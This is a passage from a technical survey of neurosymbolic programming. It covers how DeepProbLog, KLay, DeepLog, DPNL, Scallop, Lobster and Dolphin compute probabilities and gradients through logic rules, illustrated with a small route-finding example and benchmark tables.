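| `digit(img2,1)` | 0.8 |

The chain rule carries these slopes into the network. For a weight θ inside it, with outputs p1, p2 and so on, the slope of the loss L is

```
dL/dθ  =  dL/dP × ( dP/dp1 × dp1/dθ  +  dP/dp2 × dp2/dθ  +  ... )
```

Every dP/dp comes from the logic, and every dp/dθ comes from standard neural network training software. Any type of network works if its outputs form a probability distribution.

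All four slopes in the table are positive, but the outputs for one image can't all rise together because they must add up to one. The network computes a raw score for each digit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When softmax is taken into account, P rises by 0.08 per unit increase in the raw score of zero for `img1` and falls by 0.03 per unit increase in the raw score of one. A training step therefore raises the probability that the network assigns to `img1` being a zero, although the data doesn't label it as one.

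The same mechanism would strengthen a wrong reading if the network initially gave one plus zero the higher probability. Other pairs of images correct such errors. Sums of 0 and 18 have only one proof each, so they label both images, while a sum of 9 has ten proofs and gives much weaker guidance. In tasks that lack such corrections, a network can learn wrong meanings for its outputs and still give correct answers.

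Rules can also contain learnable numbers. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a version of the task in which random numbers replace some of the correct sums, and the program learns the fraction replaced along with the network's weights. Other programs can reuse the trained digit network, for example to add multi-digit numbers without further training, because rules supply the place values.

### Why overlapping proofs cannot be added

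Several routes on a map can exist at once, whereas different readings of an image are mutually exclusive. Adding the probabilities of the two routes from a to c gives 1.22 because the sum counts twice the case in which all three edges are present. That case has a probability of 0.36, and subtracting it once gives the correct 0.86.

Neural facts can overlap in the same way. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. A network reads the coins from images, and the training data record only wins and losses. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 for heads and 0.5 for a red ball, they add up to 1.6, but the correct probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96.

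Subtracting overlaps is easy for two proofs. For three, the calculation subtracts the overlap of each pair and then adds back the overlap of all three. In general, n proofs can require 2ⁿ − 1 terms, or more than a million for 20 proofs. ProbLog and DeepProbLog instead use knowledge compilation, which rewrites the formula before any arithmetic.

### Compiling the formula into a circuit

The two explanations of `path(a,c)` give the first formula below. A compiler turns it into the second, which is true in exactly the same cases:

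```
edge(a,c)  ∨  (edge(a,b) ∧ edge(b,c))
edge(a,c)  ∨  (¬edge(a,c) ∧ edge(a,b) ∧ edge(b,c))
```

The second formula has the two properties required for conversion to arithmetic. It is deterministic, meaning that no two alternatives of an "or" can be true together, and decomposable, meaning that no two parts of an "and" mention the same fact. These properties serve the same purpose as PRISM's exclusiveness and independence conditions, but a knowledge compiler, if it finishes, establishes them for any formula without the programmer's help.

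Replacing "or" by addition, "and" by multiplication and each fact by its probability turns the formula into an arithmetic circuit. A negated fact gets one minus the probability of the fact:

```
+                          0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86
    edge(a,c)              0.5
    ×                      0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36
        ¬edge(a,c)         1 − 0.5 = 0.5
        edge(a,b)          0.9
        edge(b,c)          0.8
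```

The condition `¬edge(a,c)` appears in neither proof. The proof through b needs two edges and holds whether or not the direct edge exists. The compiler added the negation so that the two branches wouldn't count the same cases. The second branch therefore covers only part of the proof through b, and its value is 0.36, while the proof has probability 0.72. Someone who read the branch as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the route through b requires there to be no direct edge.

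The number of branches can change as well. Another compiler might start from the route through b and produce

```
(edge(a,b) ∧ edge(b,c))
∨  (¬edge(a,b) ∧ edge(a,c))
∨  (edge(a,b) ∧ ¬edge(b,c) ∧ edge(a,c))
```

This circuit gives 0.72 + 0.05 + 0.09, again 0.86. It keeps the proof through b whole and splits the direct proof in two. The compiler's choices change the branches but not the probability, so the proofs from before compilation are a better explanation of why the conclusion holds. Those proofs aren't enough to check the number, because they don't show that the compiler rewrote them correctly. Only some systems, such as XLOG, certify that step.

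The same circuit can compute other quantities with other operations, but some of these require a third property, smoothness. In their survey of semirings, Derkinderen and colleagues call a circuit smooth if all alternatives of an "or" mention the same facts. The first circuit above isn't smooth because its first branch leaves out the edges through b. This doesn't affect probability calculations, since the chances that an edge is present and absent add up to one. To find the most likely single combination of edges that allows a path, a system replaces addition with the maximum. The circuit then returns 0.5 instead of the correct 0.36, because it doesn't account for whether each of the other two edges is present or absent. Systems can add the missing facts while they evaluate the circuit.

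### Slopes from the same circuit

Training needs the slope of the query's probability with respect to each fact. DeepProbLog gets all the slopes in the same pass as the probability by changing what the circuit calculates with. A semiring is a set of values with one operation for "or" and one for "and", and in the gradient semiring each value is a pair. The first entry is a probability p, and the second is the list ∇p of its slopes. The operations are the ordinary rules for differentiating sums and products:

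```
(p, ∇p) ⊕ (q, ∇q)  =  (p + q,  ∇p + ∇q)
(p, ∇p) ⊗ (q, ∇q)  =  (p × q,  q∇p + p∇q)
```

A fact with a learnable probability starts with a slope of 1 for itself and 0 for all others. Its negation starts with −1, since making a fact more likely makes its negation less likely by the same amount. With the slopes in the order a–c, a–b, b–c, the route circuit gives

```
edge(a,c)                         (0.5,   [ 1,     0,    0   ])
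¬edge(a,c)                        (0.5,   [−1,     0,    0   ])
edge(a,b)                         (0.9,   [ 0,     1,    0   ])
edge(b,c)                         (0.8,   [ 0,     0,    1   ])

edge(a,b) ⊗ edge(b,c)             (0.72,  [ 0,     0.8,  0.9 ])
... ⊗ ¬edge(a,c)                  (0.36,  [−0.72,  0.40, 0.45])
... ⊕ edge(a,c)                   (0.86,  [ 0.28,  0.40, 0.45])
```

Raising the probability of the direct edge by 0.01 therefore raises the probability of a path by 0.0028. The slope of 0.28 is the probability that the route through b is missing, which is the only case where the direct edge matters. T-PRISM's slopes for the same program are 1, 0.8 and 0.9. They are larger because its score increases with every additional proof, even when the conclusion already has one.

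A direct road makes a path more likely overall, even though the second branch contains the negated fact. That branch contributes −0.72 to the slope of the direct edge, but the first contributes 1, so the slope is 0.28. If a neural network supplied one of the three probabilities, training would start from that fact's slope and continue into the network by the chain rule.

### Compile once, evaluate often

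Evaluating a compiled circuit takes time proportional to its size, but computing these probabilities is #P-hard, so a compiler may run for a very long time or produce an enormous circuit. This difficulty led TensorLog to count weighted proofs instead. In one system, the circuits for adding one-, two- and three-digit numbers have 776, 12,660 and 1,015,867 nodes.

The approach is practical because a circuit depends on the formula and not on the probabilities. Adding two digits has 19 possible answers, so 19 circuits cover every pair of images, and each new pair changes only the numbers at the leaves. Training goes through thousands of pairs many times, so the time spent compiling is spread over many evaluations. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLAY*, call this "compile once and evaluate often". The benefit shrinks when each example has its own formula. For example,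 changing the weight of an existing road leaves the route circuit as it is, but a new road can add proofs and require a new circuit.

### Running circuits on a GPU

Most systems ran their compiled circuits on a CPU, one node at a time. GPUs are fast when they apply one operation to many numbers at once, but the connections in a compiled circuit are few and irregular. Maene and colleagues generated random circuits, the largest of which had fewer than one in a million of the possible connections between layers. Earlier researchers had concluded that such circuits were too sparse to run well on GPUs.

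KLay, the system of Maene and colleagues, gets around this by sorting the nodes into layers. Leaves form layer 0, and every other node goes one layer above its highest input. Product layers alternate with sum layers. If a node takes an input from further down, KLay adds filler nodes that pass the value up unchanged, so each layer depends only on the one directly below it.

Two lists of positions then describe each layer. The first specifies which values to fetch from the layer below, an operation called indexing. The second specifies which of the fetched values belong to the same node and need to be multiplied or added together, an operation called scatter. For the route circuit, with the facts in the order `edge(a,c)`, `¬edge(a,c)`, `edge(a,b)`, `edge(b,c)`, the calculation is

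```
layer 0                        [0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8]
fetch positions 1, 2, 3, 4     [0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8]
multiply by group 1, 2, 2, 2   [0.5, 0.36]             layer 1
fetch positions 1, 2           [0.5, 0.36]
add by group 1, 1              [0.86]                  layer 2
```

The first entry of layer 1 is a filler that carries the direct edge up to the final sum. Standard tensor libraries have fast versions of both operations, so KLay needs no chip-specific code.

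KLay also merges identical parts. It gives each leaf a hash, a number computed from the fact and whether it is negated. The hash of any other node combines the hashes of its inputs, regardless of their order. Nodes with the same hash have the same structure beneath them, so KLay keeps only one copy. Finding all the duplicates takes time proportional to the number of connections. The method also works across circuits, so the 19 circuits for digit addition can become one circuit with 19 outputs and shared parts.

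Maene and colleagues timed a pass up and back down the circuit for four tasks. The table gives the times in milliseconds for KLay on a GPU and for node-by-node evaluation on a CPU. Node-by-node evaluation was faster on the CPU than on the GPU in every case.

| Task | Nodes in KLay | One example: node by node | One example: KLay | 128 examples: node by node | 128 examples: KLay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
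| 4×4 Sudoku | 3,926 | 17.4 | 0.46 | 21.6 | 3.0 |
| Paths on a 4×4 grid | 6,590 | 46.1 | 0.49 | 55.5 | 2.5 |
| Labels in a hierarchy | 26,306 | 127 | 1.0 | 122 | 8.8 |
| Paths on a 12×12 game map | 1,155,063 | 11,485 | 1.6 | 12,226 | 73 |

On the game map, KLay is about 7,000 times faster than node-by-node evaluation for a single example. With 128 examples at once, as is usual in training, it is about 170 times faster, and on the Sudoku task the speedup falls from 38 times to 7. The speedup shrinks largely because node-by-node evaluation can also process the examples in a batch in parallel.

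Installing KLay in DeepProbLog cut the time for one pass through the training data for two-digit addition from 323 seconds to 1.25. Scallop, which saves work by keeping only the best few proofs, took 601 seconds. Part of the gain comes from batch processing, which neither DeepProbLog alone nor Scallop could do. KLay speeds up only the evaluation, so it does not help when a formula is too hard to compile.

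KLay's version of the circuit is harder to read than the compiler's. It consists of lists of positions, its fillers don't correspond to any reasoning step, and a merged node can belong to several conclusions. To find out what a node means, a developer would have to trace the positions back to the leaves and look up which fact each leaf represents.

### One machine for several logics

DeepProbLog is one of many systems that combine logic with neural networks, and most have their own language and arithmetic code. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) propose a machine that these systems can share. A programmer writes in a language such as DeepProbLog, and the machine translates the program into an intermediate language of formulas that have no variables left to fill in by search. Each part of a formula is labeled with the kind of value it has, such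 as true or false, a probability, or a degree of truth. The machine then builds circuits from these formulas, which run on KLay.

DeepLog's example is an alarm that should go off during a burglary or an earthquake. One network processes video and another processes data from a seismic sensor. DeepLog rewrites "burglary or earthquake" as "burglary, or earthquake and no burglary". If the probability is 0.7 for a burglary and 0.01 for an earthquake, it computes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.703.

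Changing the labels switches the same formula to fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth and needs no compilation. In the common product version, "and" multiplies two values and "or" turns x and y into x + y − xy. For the alarm this also gives 0.703, and for `path(a,c)` it gives the correct 0.86. The fuzzy result differs from the true probability once two proofs share a fact. Suppose the route program gains an edge from c to a fourth place d, with probability 0.5. The true probability of a path from a to d is 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43. Under the step rule, the two routes to d have the values 0.25 and 0.36, and the fuzzy "or" combines them into 0.25 + 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.52, because it treats the shared edge as if each route had its own copy.

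If the programmer replaces the step rule with the rule that extends a path at its far end, the fuzzy calculation combines the routes to c first and returns 0.43. The two programs have the same least model, and compilation gives both the same probability. To interpret the fuzzy result, a reader would need to know which of the two rules the programmer chose.

Derkinderen and colleagues also used DeepLog to compare two roles for rules. In DeepProbLog, the rules compute the answer from the network's outputs. In other systems, a network predicts the answer directly, and the rules only add a penalty to the loss when its predictions break them. The table shows the median accuracy on addition when both approaches use probabilities.

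| Digits per number | Rules compute the sum | Rules only in the loss | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 0.04% | 0% |

When the rules compute the sum, the network only has to recognise single digits, however long the numbers are, whereas a network trained with the rules in its loss also has to learn addition. Only the first kind of system derives its answer through a proof that can be inspected, because the second doesn't use the rules to make predictions after training.

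DeepLog on a GPU answered one-digit queries about 11,000 times as fast as the original DeepProbLog on a CPU, and three-digit queries about 870 times as fast. These times leave out compilation. The formulas were also easy, because the proofs of a sum exclude one another and, as Derkinderen and colleagues point out, their probabilities can be added correctly without compilation. The results are therefore little evidence of how DeepLog would perform on programs with many overlapping proofs, such as those that find routes through a dense network.

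How the programmer writes the rules makes a large difference, as it does in PRISM. The usual program builds two whole numbers from their digits and adds them. A second program adds column by column with a carry, repeating the same small calculation. With this second program, DeepLog added ten-digit numbers with 85% accuracy in about 6 milliseconds per batch. The program also records intermediate results that a person could check one at a time. Not every problem can be split into repeated steps like this.

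In *DeepLog*, Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026) turned the design into software for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. Each component carries symbolic labels that describe what its inputs and outputs mean, for instance that an entry is the probability of a particular statement. The software uses these labels to connect components, convert between kinds of values and detect mismatches while the program runs. A developer who connects a component that expects probabilities to one that produces fuzzy degrees would not have to write the conversion.

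A conventional system first collects the proofs and then calculates with them. In DeepLog, the logic engine "does not construct a proof", in the words of Manhaeve and colleagues, but calls functions that immediately return pieces of the final computation. Developers can still identify the inputs and outputs by their labels, but to see the steps in between, they have to record them separately during the search or run an ordinary proof search afterwards.

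### Searching without the full formula

A query's provenance is the formula that lists all its proofs, recording which basic facts can produce the conclusion. For long numbers or dense maps, this formula can be so large that a system runs out of time before compilation begins. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the formula by assigning values to the uncertain facts one at a time and stopping as soon as the values chosen so far determine the query's answer.

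DPNL relies on a test called an oracle. Given the facts decided so far, the oracle returns "yes" if the query holds for all possible values of the remaining facts, "no" if it fails for all of them, and "unknown" otherwise. After "yes" or "no", DPNL is finished with every case that shares those decided facts. After "unknown", it picks an undecided fact and continues separately with each of its possible values.

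DeepProbLog programs without negation have a simple oracle. The oracle first runs Prolog with only the facts that the search has already made true. If the query has a proof, the result is "yes", because further facts can never invalidate a proof. Otherwise, it runs Prolog again, this time also assuming that every undecided fact is true. If the query still has no proof, the result is "no".

On the route program, with the direct edge decided first, the search settles all eight combinations of edges in four groups:

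| Edges decided so far | Probability | Oracle | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | unknown | 0 | 1 |
| a–c present | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| a–c absent, a–b absent | 0.05 | no | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| a–c absent, a–b present, b–c present | 0.36 | yes | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| a–c absent, a–b present, b–c absent | 0.09 | no | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The table omits the two intermediate steps at which the oracle also returns "unknown". A "yes" adds the group's probability to the lower bound, and a "no" subtracts it from the upper bound. The true probability always lies between the two bounds. Once the search has settled every group, both bounds equal the exact probability.

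Valentin and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of undecided facts. When every fact is decided, the oracle must return the right answer. Otherwise, DPNL either gets a correct "yes" or "no" from the oracle or splits the group into non-overlapping smaller groups that together cover it, each with one fewer undecided fact. If the oracle returns "unknown" more often than necessary, the result is still correct, but the search takes longer.

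The search can also stop early. In the table, after the third settled group, the probability lies between 0.86 and 0.95, so the midpoint, 0.905, is off by at most 0.045. A user can set the permitted error in advance, as an absolute amount or a factor, or set a time limit and accept the interval reached by then. Other methods instead limit the number of proofs, keeping only the best few, and their error depends on how much probability the discarded proofs had.

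In tests without neural networks, ProbLog was faster than DPNL on graphs with up to five places. On graphs with seven or more, ProbLog ran out of time, while DPNL finished when its oracle used a logic solver. Valentin and colleagues then trained digit-recognition networks on sums. The table gives the accuracy and the reasoning time per training example.

| Digits per number | DPNL, exact | DPNL, time limit | DeepProbLog |
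|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 91.0%, 0.48 s |
| 3 | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | out of time |
| 4 | 83.2%, 6.1 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | out of time |
| 8 | out of time | 72.3%, 1.9 s | out of time |

Each additional digit makes exact DPNL 13 to 16 times slower, so the method delays the exponential growth in running time but does not remove it. The accuracy for eight digits had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs. A-NeSI, which trains a second network to approximate the probability calculation, reached 70.2% accuracy on that task and took about a hundredth of a second per example.

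DPNL was the only exact method in this comparison to complete the four-digit problem, but the comparison included neither KLay nor DeepLog. Derkinderen and colleagues had already reported exact four-digit results in 2025, taking 0.05 seconds per query on a GPU after compilation. They had also reached ten digits with the column-by-column program. DPNL's advantage is more convincing for problems that have no shortcut like that program and whose formulas are too large to build.

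In another experiment, DPNL and DeepProbLog classified pictures of leaves by plant species. Networks predicted the margin, shape and texture of each leaf, and a fixed decision tree turned these three features into one of 11 species. DPNL reached 80.8% accuracy in about ten minutes, and DeepProbLog reached 43.3% in about an hour. Both methods are exact, so they should compute the same probabilities when given the same network outputs and rules. The search may explain the difference in speed, but the difference in accuracy must have another cause, such as the training settings or the way each program represents the task.

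The bounds are always correct, but useful only when the search has had enough time. Valentin and colleagues trained a system to judge whether a 4×4 grid of digit images was a valid Sudoku, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. With limits of up to 0.05 seconds per example, accuracy stayed at 50% or below. It rose to 82% at 0.07 seconds and 88% at 0.08. When the search has resolved little, the interval between the bounds is close to the full range from 0 to 1, and the system learns little from it.

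Valentin and colleagues describe the symbolic part of such systems as "structured and inspectable", but their experiments measure only accuracy and time. By default, DPNL returns a probability or an interval and keeps no list of proofs. A developer could save the settled groups, but for the route program the two "yes" groups are the two branches of the compiled circuit, one of which requires the direct edge to be absent. On a large problem, the list would also be as long as the search.

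A reader who wants a reason for one conclusion needs only one "yes" group, because running Prolog on the facts that are true in that group produces an ordinary proof. This works only if the oracle is based on logical rules. DPNL also accepts ordinary program code as the symbolic part. Its oracle then runs the code and returns "unknown" if the code tries to read an undecided value. A "yes" in this case means that the code reached the answer without needing the undecided values, but there is no proof to recover.

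The interval gives a guaranteed limit on the error of an unfinished calculation. Valentin and colleagues adapted earlier methods that approximate probabilities with such guarantees to the training of neural networks. The guarantee does not cover errors in the network's outputs. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the wrong digit, DPNL can still return a narrow interval that is correct for that wrong input.

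## Keeping the best few proofs for each conclusion

DPNL saves work by stopping a search early. A system can also save work by limiting in advance how many proofs it keeps for each conclusion. In *Scallop*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed computing a conclusion's probability from only its k most probable proofs, where the user chooses k. In a second *Scallop* paper, Li, Huang and Naik (2023) turned the idea into a full programming language of the same name. The method depends on a general technique from database research for attaching information to facts.

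### One program, several kinds of tag

Database users often want to know which stored rows a result came from. In 2007, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen proposed giving every input fact a tag and combining the tags whenever a query combines facts. The tags form a provenance semiring. Like the semiring that DeepProbLog uses for its slopes, it has an operation ⊗ for "and", an operation ⊕ for "or", and tags 0 for "false" and 1 for "true". The operations follow most of the rules of ordinary multiplication and addition: order and grouping do not matter, 0 and 1 behave as usual, and ⊗ distributes over ⊕.

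In the route program, every choice of tags leads to the same expression for `path(a,c)`:

```
t(a,c)  ⊕  ( t(a,b) ⊗ t(b,c) )
```

Only the meaning of the symbols changes. The table abbreviates each edge to two letters.

| Tags | Tag of `edge(a,b)` | "And" | "Or" | Tag of `path(a,c)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth values | true | both are true | at least one is true | true |
| Max-min scores | 0.9 | the smaller | the larger | 0.8 |
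| Lineage | {ab} | union | union | {ab, bc, ac} |
| Why-provenance | {{ab}} | merge every pair of sets | collect all the sets | {{ac}, {ab, bc}} |

*Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) lists lineage and why-provenance among the standard examples. Lineage shows that all three edges contribute, but not that the direct edge is enough by itself. Why-provenance records the two alternatives separately.

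The max-min score of 0.8 is the weight of the weakest edge on the best route. It is not a probability, and for a long route it can be far higher than the chance that the whole route exists. A route of ten edges, each with weight 0.8, still scores 0.8, although the chance that all ten exist is about 0.11.

*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) explains that the usual definition of provenance combines the tags of all derivation trees, and a loop produces infinitely many trees. Scallop therefore requires absorption, which means that x ⊕ (x ⊗ y) must equal x. A proof that uses the same facts as another, plus extra ones, then doesn't change the combined tag. Max-min scores satisfy this condition, since the larger of 0.5 and min(0.5, 0.9) is 0.5. Ordinary sums and products do not, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 is 0.95.

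### How Scallop runs a program

Scallop extends Datalog with negation, arithmetic and operations such as counting. The route program looks much as before:

```
rel edge = {0.9::("a","b"), 0.8::("b","c"), 0.5::("a","c")}
rel path(x,y) = edge(x,y)
rel path(x,y) = edge(x,z) and path(z,y)
```

The programmer chooses the kind of tag separately, either using one of the 18 that come with Scallop or writing a new one. Scallop extends the semiring's "and" and "or" with an operation for "not" and another that checks whether a tag has stopped changing. The rules then run forward in rounds. With max-min scores, the first round gives `path(a,c)` a score of 0.5 from the direct edge. The second finds the route through b and raises the score to 0.8. The third changes nothing, so the run ends.

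Ordinary Datalog would stop one round earlier, because the second round adds no new atom. Li and colleagues show a larger difference in a three-by-three maze. The first path to the target runs through a cell that probably contains an enemy, and scores 0.1. Better paths raise the score to 0.2 in round four and 0.9 in round six, but ordinary Datalog would stop after four rounds.

Scallop also applies negation to tags. If a cell contains an enemy with probability 0.8, Scallop keeps the cell in the list of safe cells with a max-min score of 0.2, so later rules can still use it and training can still correct the network that predicted the enemy.

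Li and colleagues used such rules to play a simplified Pac-Man game on a five-by-five grid. A network identifies what is in each cell, and the system uses the rules to search for a path to the goal that avoids enemies. After 50 practice games, the system won 99.4% of its games. A network without rules won 84.9% after 50,000 practice games. The comparison is uneven because the rules already contain the layout of the game and the legal moves, which the other network had to learn.

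The program also gives every grid cell a probability of 0.99, although the cells certainly exist. The 0.99 is a penalty that makes longer paths score lower. It appears in the program's proofs next to the network's estimates, in the same format, so a reader could easily mistake it for one of them.

### Top-k proofs

A max-min score doesn't show which input facts it came from. In Scallop's top-k-proofs setting, a tag is a list of at most k sets of input facts. Huang and colleagues call each set a proof, but it is an explanation in the sense introduced with the route program.

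For "or", Scallop pools the explanations of both alternatives. For "and", it merges every explanation of one condition with every explanation of the other and drops contradictory results, such as one image showing both a three and a five. After each operation, it multiplies the probabilities of the facts in each explanation and keeps the k explanations with the highest products. For `path(a,c)` this gives

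```
{edge(a,b), edge(b,c)}     0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
{edge(a,c)}                0.5

k = 1   keeps the first    probability 0.72
k = 2   keeps both         probability 0.86
```

Once Scallop has finished applying the rules, it computes the probability that at least one remaining explanation holds, using the same kind of exact circuit as DeepProbLog. There are only two explanations here, so k = 2 gives the exact answer.

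When both routes continued from c to a fourth place, fuzzy logic counted the fact they shared twice. Scallop avoids this because its tags list facts, and with k = 2 it gives the longer path the correct probability of 0.43.

Pruning can save a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues describe a question about animals in a photograph that also requires general knowledge, such as the fact that a giraffe is a mammal. Keeping every explanation produced 2,619 of them and took 14 minutes. Setting k = 3 produced 39 and took half a second.

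### What pruning discards

Huang and colleagues prove that the error is at most the total probability of the discarded explanations. For k = 1 in the route program, this bound is 0.5 and the actual error is 0.14. A user who has only the retained explanations cannot calculate the bound, whereas DPNL's interval is available whenever the search stops.

Scallop prunes after every operation, before it knows what later rules will need. Suppose a rule asks whether there is a path from a to c and the direct road is also open:

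```
rel both() = path("a","c") and edge("a","c")
```

The direct edge is itself a path, so the correct probability is 0.5. With k = 1, however, Scallop has already kept only the route through b as its proof of `path(a,c)`. When it adds the direct edge, it gets an explanation with all three edges, two of them unnecessary, and a probability of 0.36.

Huang and colleagues state that the retained explanations are the k most probable overall if the program has no mutually exclusive facts. This example has none, but the claim still fails because both conditions can rely on the same edge. Because pruning breaks the distributive law, Scallop would have kept the direct edge and returned 0.5 if the programmer had written the two kinds of path as separate rules for `both`.

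Negation causes a more serious problem. Suppose the program asks whether c is cut off from a:

```
rel cut_off() = not path("a","c")
```

The correct probability is 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. With k = 1, Scallop negates only the route through b, which fails if either of its edges is missing. It then keeps the more likely of these two failures, the missing edge from b to c, and returns 0.2. The retained explanation is wrong as well as incomplete, because a missing edge from b to c does not cut off c while the direct road is open. Without negation, every retained explanation establishes its conclusion, so any error from dropping the others makes the computed probability too low.

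### How pruning affects training

The table shows how much the value of `path(a,c)` changes with each edge's probability. This slope is zero for any input fact that appears in no retained explanation.

| Tags | Value | Slope for a–c | Slope for a–b | Slope for b–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best explanation | 0.72 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Best two explanations | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

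Suppose a network reads these edges from a map, and the only training label is that c is reachable from a. With k = 1, training makes the network more confident about the two edges through b and leaves its estimate for the direct road unchanged. If the map shows only the direct road, this increases the lead of the wrong explanation. By contrast, training on an example labelled "not reachable" weakens the leading explanation until another overtakes it and is weakened in turn.

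Huang and colleagues argue that training can tolerate this because a good network gives most of the probability to a few explanations. That is less true at the start, when an untrained network spreads its probabilities widely and the choice of the best explanation is close to arbitrary. Their results on handwritten digits show when a single explanation is not enough:

| Task | Most explanations for one answer | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | DeepProbLog |
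|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 10 | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Add four digits | 670 | 47.1% | 95.5% | 95.1% | no result |
| Sort two digits | 55 | 80.4% | 91.6% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Sort four digits | 715 | 68.7% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Keeping three proofs out of as many as 670 was enough for Scallop to learn to add four digits. Computing time rises quickly with k, the number of proofs kept for each conclusion, because the final probability calculation can grow exponentially. In tests by Li and colleagues, one pass through the training data for this task took 77 seconds with k = 3 and 4,329 seconds with k = 10. DeepProbLog was far slower than Scallop at the time, but exact circuits on GPUs have since overtaken Scallop on some addition tasks.

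### How much evidence a reader gets

Li and colleagues recommend starting with k = 3 and tuning the choice of tags for accuracy and speed, like any other training setting. That choice also determines what a person can later learn about a prediction. With k = 1, a reader of the route program sees only the route through b, and might conclude that closing the road from b to c would cut off c. Setting k = 2 also shows the direct road, which would remain.

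A reader also can't tell from a short list whether it is complete. With k = 1, the explanation kept may be the only one or the best of several hundred. Finding fewer than k explanations suggests that nothing is missing, but an earlier pruning step may still have removed some. The published operations also do not delete an explanation that merely adds facts to another, so a redundant explanation can take one of the k places.

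Huang and colleagues suggest using a larger k in training and a smaller one once the system is in use. This makes predictions faster but leaves the least evidence for the predictions that affect people. For a disputed case, a developer could rerun the rules with a larger k if someone saved the network's probabilities. The tagged differentiable version normally returns only a probability and its slopes, so the developer would also have to extract the proofs before the system converts them to that output.

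### Pathfinder

Pathfinder is a visual puzzle in which a dark image contains two white dots and several dashed curves. The task is to decide whether a dashed line connects the dots. Li and colleagues lay a coarse grid over the image. A network estimates the probability that each grid point contains a dot and that a dash joins each pair of neighbouring points. The rules do the rest:

```
rel path(p,q) = dash(p,q)
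rel path(p,q) = path(p,r) and dash(r,q)
rel connected() = dot(p) and dot(q) and path(p,q) and p != q
```

Each version of the task has 600,000 training images, labeled only yes or no. The labels don't show where the dashes are. If the label is yes, training strengthens the network's predictions of the dashes and dots in the retained explanations, and if it is no, training weakens them. The network has to learn what a dash looks like from these corrections.

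Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025), in *Lobster*, give the following accuracies, which come from the 2023 work on Scallop:

| Image size | Neural network | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels | 71.40% | 87.42% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 49.80% | 89.46% |

Guessing gives about 50%, so the neural network in the comparison learned nothing useful from the larger images. But the table overstates what the rules contribute. Li and colleagues report a gain of only about four percentage points over the type of image network their own system uses. Purely neural methods have also improved. *Dolphin* (Naik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a recurrent network from 2023 that reached 95% on the small images and 94% on the larger ones.

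The rules still have an advantage over those networks, because a developer can draw the retained path over the image and see whether it follows the dashes. The accuracy figures do not measure how often it does, since a "yes" answer can be correct even if the path crosses empty background. Li and colleagues inspected the facts that networks passed to the rules in their experiments and found that wrong facts were the main source of error. In a task about family relationships, for example, the language model extracted only 84.69% of the relationships correctly.

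### Lobster: the whole program on a GPU

Scallop runs its rules on a CPU, while the neural network runs on a GPU. Lobster, by Biberstein and colleagues, runs the rules on the GPU too, without requiring changes to existing Scallop programs. It translates these programs into a small instruction language called APM (Abstract Parallel Machine).

GPU threads work in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, so programs with many branches run poorly. Allocating memory during a calculation is also slow. APM therefore has no branches, and each instruction processes whole columns of data in memory reserved beforehand. A relation such as `edge` becomes one column for starting places, one for destinations and one for tags.

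To apply the step rule, Lobster matches each edge with the paths that start where the edge ends. It first indexes the paths by starting place. Each thread then counts the matches for one edge. In the route program, the edge from a to b has one match, `path(b,c)`, and the other two edges have none. A running total of these counts gives each thread its own place to write results, so the threads don't overwrite each other's results. Finally, Lobster sorts the results and merges the tags of duplicates with "or". Here it finds `path(a,c)` twice and keeps the more probable explanation.

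Lobster supports top-k proofs only for k = 1 because every entry in a column must have the same size. It reserves space for a fixed number of facts, which Biberstein and colleagues set at 300, and this was enough for all their tests. They expect that Lobster could be extended to larger k, but find one proof sufficient for most practical applications.

The speed-up over Scallop depends on how much of the work the rules account for:

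| Task | Lobster compared with Scallop |
|---|---|
| Training on four tasks | 1.2 to 16 times faster |
| Training on Pathfinder | 32 hours instead of 41 |
| Checking one program for likely faults | about 19 times faster |
| Predicting how RNA molecules fold | often about 100 times faster |
| Shortest RNA molecule | 40% slower |

Lobster's average speedup over eight applications was 5.3 times. Pathfinder gains little because much of its training time goes to the neural network, which Lobster doesn't change. The Pac-Man game gains more because it has to search extensively for safe paths. The fault checker uses max-min scores, so it keeps no explanations.

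### Dolphin: symbols on the CPU, tags on the GPU

Naik and colleagues' system, Dolphin, instead has the CPU work out which symbols combine and the GPU calculate the tags for a whole batch of examples at once. When Dolphin adds two digits, for instance, the CPU works out once that 3 and 4 make 7, and the GPU then combines the probabilities of 3 and 4 for every pair of images in the batch. Training with Dolphin was 1.7 to 47 times faster than with Scallop on the 13 benchmarks.

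Dolphin can keep several explanations on the GPU by storing them as a table with one row per explanation and one column per input fact. For the route program with k = 2, the table is

```
edge(a,c)   edge(a,b)   edge(b,c)     product
    –          0.9         0.8         0.72
   0.5          –           –          0.50
```

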